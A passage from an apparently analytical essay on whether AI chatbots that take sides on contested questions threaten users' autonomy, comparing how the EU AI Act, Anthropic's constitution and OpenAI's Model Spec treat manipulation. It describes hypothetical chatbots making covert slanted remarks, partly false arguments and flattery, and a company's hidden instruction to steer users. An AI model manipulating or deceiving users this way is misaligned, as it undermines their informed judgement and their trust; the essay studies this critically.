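Human advocates also disagree with each other, but one company's chatbot could present the same selection to everyone in town. McKenna worries most about this difference. Even if AI is no more persuasive than people, it could let a few powerful actors dominate what the paper calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss public questions.

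Finally, users can end the conversation. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and McKenna notes that people are generally alert to signs that someone is untrustworthy. The freedom to leave shows that a chatbot isn't coercing users, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because people can in principle resist that too. Leaving protects people best from the open argument, where they know what the chatbot is trying to do. The covert remarks and the unintended leaning give them no obvious reason to leave.

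The argument from overload therefore identifies a real risk, but it doesn't show that every fact-heavy conversation undermines autonomy. It is strongest when the chatbot is the user's only source and the user has no good reason to trust it. A chatbot could reduce the risk by making fewer claims and including the best objection to its position, though it would probably persuade fewer people.

### Whether chatbots should take no side

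If one-sided chatbots are a threat to autonomy, perhaps they shouldn't take sides on contested questions at all. The argument for this also has several steps:

1. A chatbot that takes a side can move many people's opinions in the same direction.
2. AI companies have no right to decide which direction that should be.
3. A chatbot that takes no side leaves the decision to its users.

Companies should therefore build chatbots that take no side.

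The first premise is well supported for conversations about the issue itself, but much less so for passing remarks in ordinary use. The second is plausible, though newspapers also take sides and few people deny their right to do so. But readers usually know where a newspaper stands and can buy a different one. The objection to chatbots is therefore stronger if their leanings are hard to see, or if a few companies supply nearly all chatbots.

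The third premise is the weakest, because any presentation can push people one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who can say that 90 percent of patients survive an operation or that 10 percent die. Patients may be more likely to agree if they hear the first version. The surgeon could give both figures, but one has to come first. A chatbot answering a question about stoves likewise has to begin with either the smoke or the heating bills.

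Giving both sides equal space isn't always neutral either. If nearly all the evidence supports one answer, an evenly divided reply makes the question look more open than it is. Mitchell and Douglas describe a climate expert who tries to persuade a sceptic by fairly setting out the evidence for and against climate change, expecting its weight to convince them.

Even if some slant is unavoidable, a company can be wrong to add the slant it prefers on purpose. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a crowded subway train. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival is late for the interview.

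Complete neutrality would also make chatbots less useful. A student preparing for a debate may want the best case for one side, and providing it doesn't override the student's judgement. Other users may find additional context irrelevant or pedantic. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, this creates a conflict between satisfying users and acting responsibly.

The argument better supports a narrower rule. A chatbot should follow the evidence on questions of fact, even if that favours one side. It shouldn't push a side on questions that depend on values, such as whether cleaner air is worth higher heating bills, unless the user asks it to. Many questions involve both, so companies would still have to decide which parts are factual and which depend on values.

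### What the law and the developers' rules cover

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The final text closely follows the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote.

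The ban applies only when all of these conditions hold, so it is much narrower than most philosophical definitions of manipulation. The covert remarks about stoves might count as a manipulative technique, but it would be hard to show that they caused significant harm. Hidden advice that led people to stop taking their medicine would be a clearer violation. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

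The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets a broader standard, under which influence can be manipulative without causing harm. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone. Claude should also protect users' epistemic autonomy, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and avoid sycophancy. It may still write a persuasive essay on request, because Claude and the user both understand that the essay doesn't necessarily express Claude's own view.

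In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A 2025 version had specifically told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and listed selective emphasis as one way of doing so. General values can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but they leave more to the model's judgement. For example, if a company gave a model a hidden instruction to criticise stoves, faithfulness to the company would conflict with honesty towards the user.

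The table shows how the three sets of rules would probably apply to the stove example.

| Chatbot | EU AI Act | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | Allows it | Allows it on request | Probably allows it on request |
| Partly false argument | Bans it only if the technique is deceptive and significant harm is likely | Opposes it as dishonest | Opposes it as dishonest |
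| Covert remarks | Bans them only if significant harm is likely | Opposes them | Probably opposes them, on grounds of honesty and human agency |
| Flattery | Rarely applies | Opposes it as sycophancy | Probably opposes it, on grounds of honesty and care |
| Unintended leaning | Rarely applies | Discourages it by asking for balance | Discourages it only indirectly |

None of the three fully addresses the unintended leaning. The law mainly targets deliberate techniques, and a written instruction to be balanced can't correct a leaning that nobody has noticed. Developers would have to test their models' answers to find it.

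Models also don't automatically follow the rules their developers write. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution and trained small models on comments that applied it to ordinary documents. Models trained on these comments throughout their initial training followed the constitution more faithfully than models trained on them only near the end. How closely a chatbot follows a rule against manipulation may therefore depend on when and how it learned the rule, as well as on the rule's wording.

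The AI Act has the narrowest rule but the strongest enforcement, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their documents at any time, and each document covers only that company's models. In the field experiment on basic income, the assistant's default model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so neither document applies to it.
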